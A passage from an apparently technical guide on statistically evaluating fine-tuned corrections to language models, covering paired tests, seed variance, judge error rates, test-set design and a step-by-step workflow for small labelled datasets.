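Running both models on the same prompts removes much of the noise, because differences in difficulty between the prompts cancel out. Suppose the original model fails on 22 of 100 prompts and the corrected model fails on 15. Only the prompts where one model fails and the other succeeds help show which is better. If the correction fixed eight prompts and broke one, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time if neither model were better. If it fixed 17 and broke ten, which gives the same totals, the probability is about 25%. The second result is also more worrying, because the corrected model fails on ten prompts that the original handled.

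A paired test compares two particular models. It doesn't show whether the same training would work again, since the random seed affects the starting values of the LoRA matrices and the order of the examples. The three identical Qwen runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the Greek test. That range of 7.7 points is larger than any difference between training recipes that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had seen in single runs, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ between two recipes, each recipe needs about

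$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. With $\sigma$ = 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points takes 11 runs per recipe, and one of 3.2 points takes 40.

Few maintainers can train 40 versions, but three runs are enough to show that a recipe is unstable. Training on 50 examples is quick, so repeating it takes little time compared with the experts' work.

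### Checking the judge and varying the test

Large tests usually need a model to judge the answers. In their experiments on repairing misaligned models, Zhang and colleagues took a majority vote of three judges and compared it with human labels on a sample, finding an agreement of 0.84. Without human labels, researchers can only compare judges with each other. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, two judges from different companies scored the same 100 answers and reached a kappa of 0.65. One of them gave identical scores in 94% of repeats, so a judge can be consistent with itself even when its scores often differ from another judge's.

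Even moderate error rates in a judge matter once failures become rare. Suppose a judge catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. If it flags 8% of the corrected model's answers, the true failure rate $p$ satisfies 0.8$p$ + 0.05(1 − $p$) = 0.08, so $p$ is 4%, and more than half of the flagged answers are good. A person can estimate the judge's error rates by marking a sample of both flagged and unflagged answers.

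Reading the sample also reveals mistakes that no correction formula can fix. Bianchi and colleagues had trained their harmfulness judge only on attempts to provoke harm, and it marked helpful answers to ordinary instructions as harmful. In the Greek project, a judge passed 23 of 58 answers from the fine-tuned Gpt-OSS for grammar, compared with 32 of 57 from the original model. The fine-tuned model scored lower because the researchers' software had left a stray formatting marker in front of the text. Without the marker, 40 of its answers passed.

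The test should differ from the training data in form as well as content. Bianchi and colleagues compared safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") with the same examples phrased as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). Models trained only on the questions complied more often with harmful instructions, which a test made up only of questions would not have detected.

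A test can favour the corrected model even if it shares no items with the training data. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used one company's models both to write training examples and to translate maths problems for the test. The original Qwen model scored 4.9 points lower on these translations than on human ones, while three fine-tuned versions scored 1.1 to 2.8 points higher on the machine translations than on the human ones, because fine-tuning had fitted them to the translating model's style. A few dozen test prompts written by people can reveal this problem and the more familiar one of training on situations close to the test.

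### An order of work for 50 labelled examples

A maintainer with 50 labelled examples should keep about 20 for testing and train on the other 30. Ten test examples would be too few. If the original model fails on nine of ten test prompts and the correction fixes five of those without breaking any, a result that lopsided would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. With 20 test prompts, fixing nine of 18 failures without breaking any would be convincing, since that would occur by chance only 0.4% of the time. Keeping 30 or more for testing would make the test more precise but leave little variety for training. The numbers below are rough defaults.

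1. Run all 50 prompts ten times each on the current model. People collected them because they saw a failure, which may have been a rare one. Prompts that hardly ever fail can't show whether the correction works.
2. Put aside about 20 prompts for the test, in whole groups that share a topic or template, and include at least one setting that won't appear in training.
3. Write a contrasting case for each of the 30 training prompts, with answers of similar length, since length alone can change how a model behaves. Add 200 to 300 ordinary prompts with the current model's own answers.
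4. Prepare the tests for side effects: about 300 harmless look-alikes, a capability benchmark, and a check that answers follow the requested format. These need little expert labelling, because refusing a harmless request is always a mistake. Measure the current model on all of them, and decide how much deterioration would be acceptable. If the refusal rate is near 5%, 300 prompts give it a margin of error of about 2.5 points.
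5. Divide the 30 training prompts into five parts. Train on four parts with LoRA, check the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the check. Use the results to choose the learning rate and the number of passes, and prefer the smallest change that corrects the fault.
6. Train with the chosen settings on all 30 prompts, using three random seeds. If the three models behave very differently, simplify the recipe or add examples before going further. Choose the version to release by its results on the side-effect tests.
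7. Run the 20 reserved prompts once on the original and the chosen model, and compare the results prompt by prompt. Two people should mark every answer without knowing which model wrote it.

If the chosen model fails this test and the maintainer changes the recipe in response, the 20 prompts no longer provide an independent check. The maintainer can add them to the training set, but will need to collect new failures to test the next version. If the model passes, training a final version on all 50 examples might improve it a little, but no labelled prompts would be left to test whether it did.
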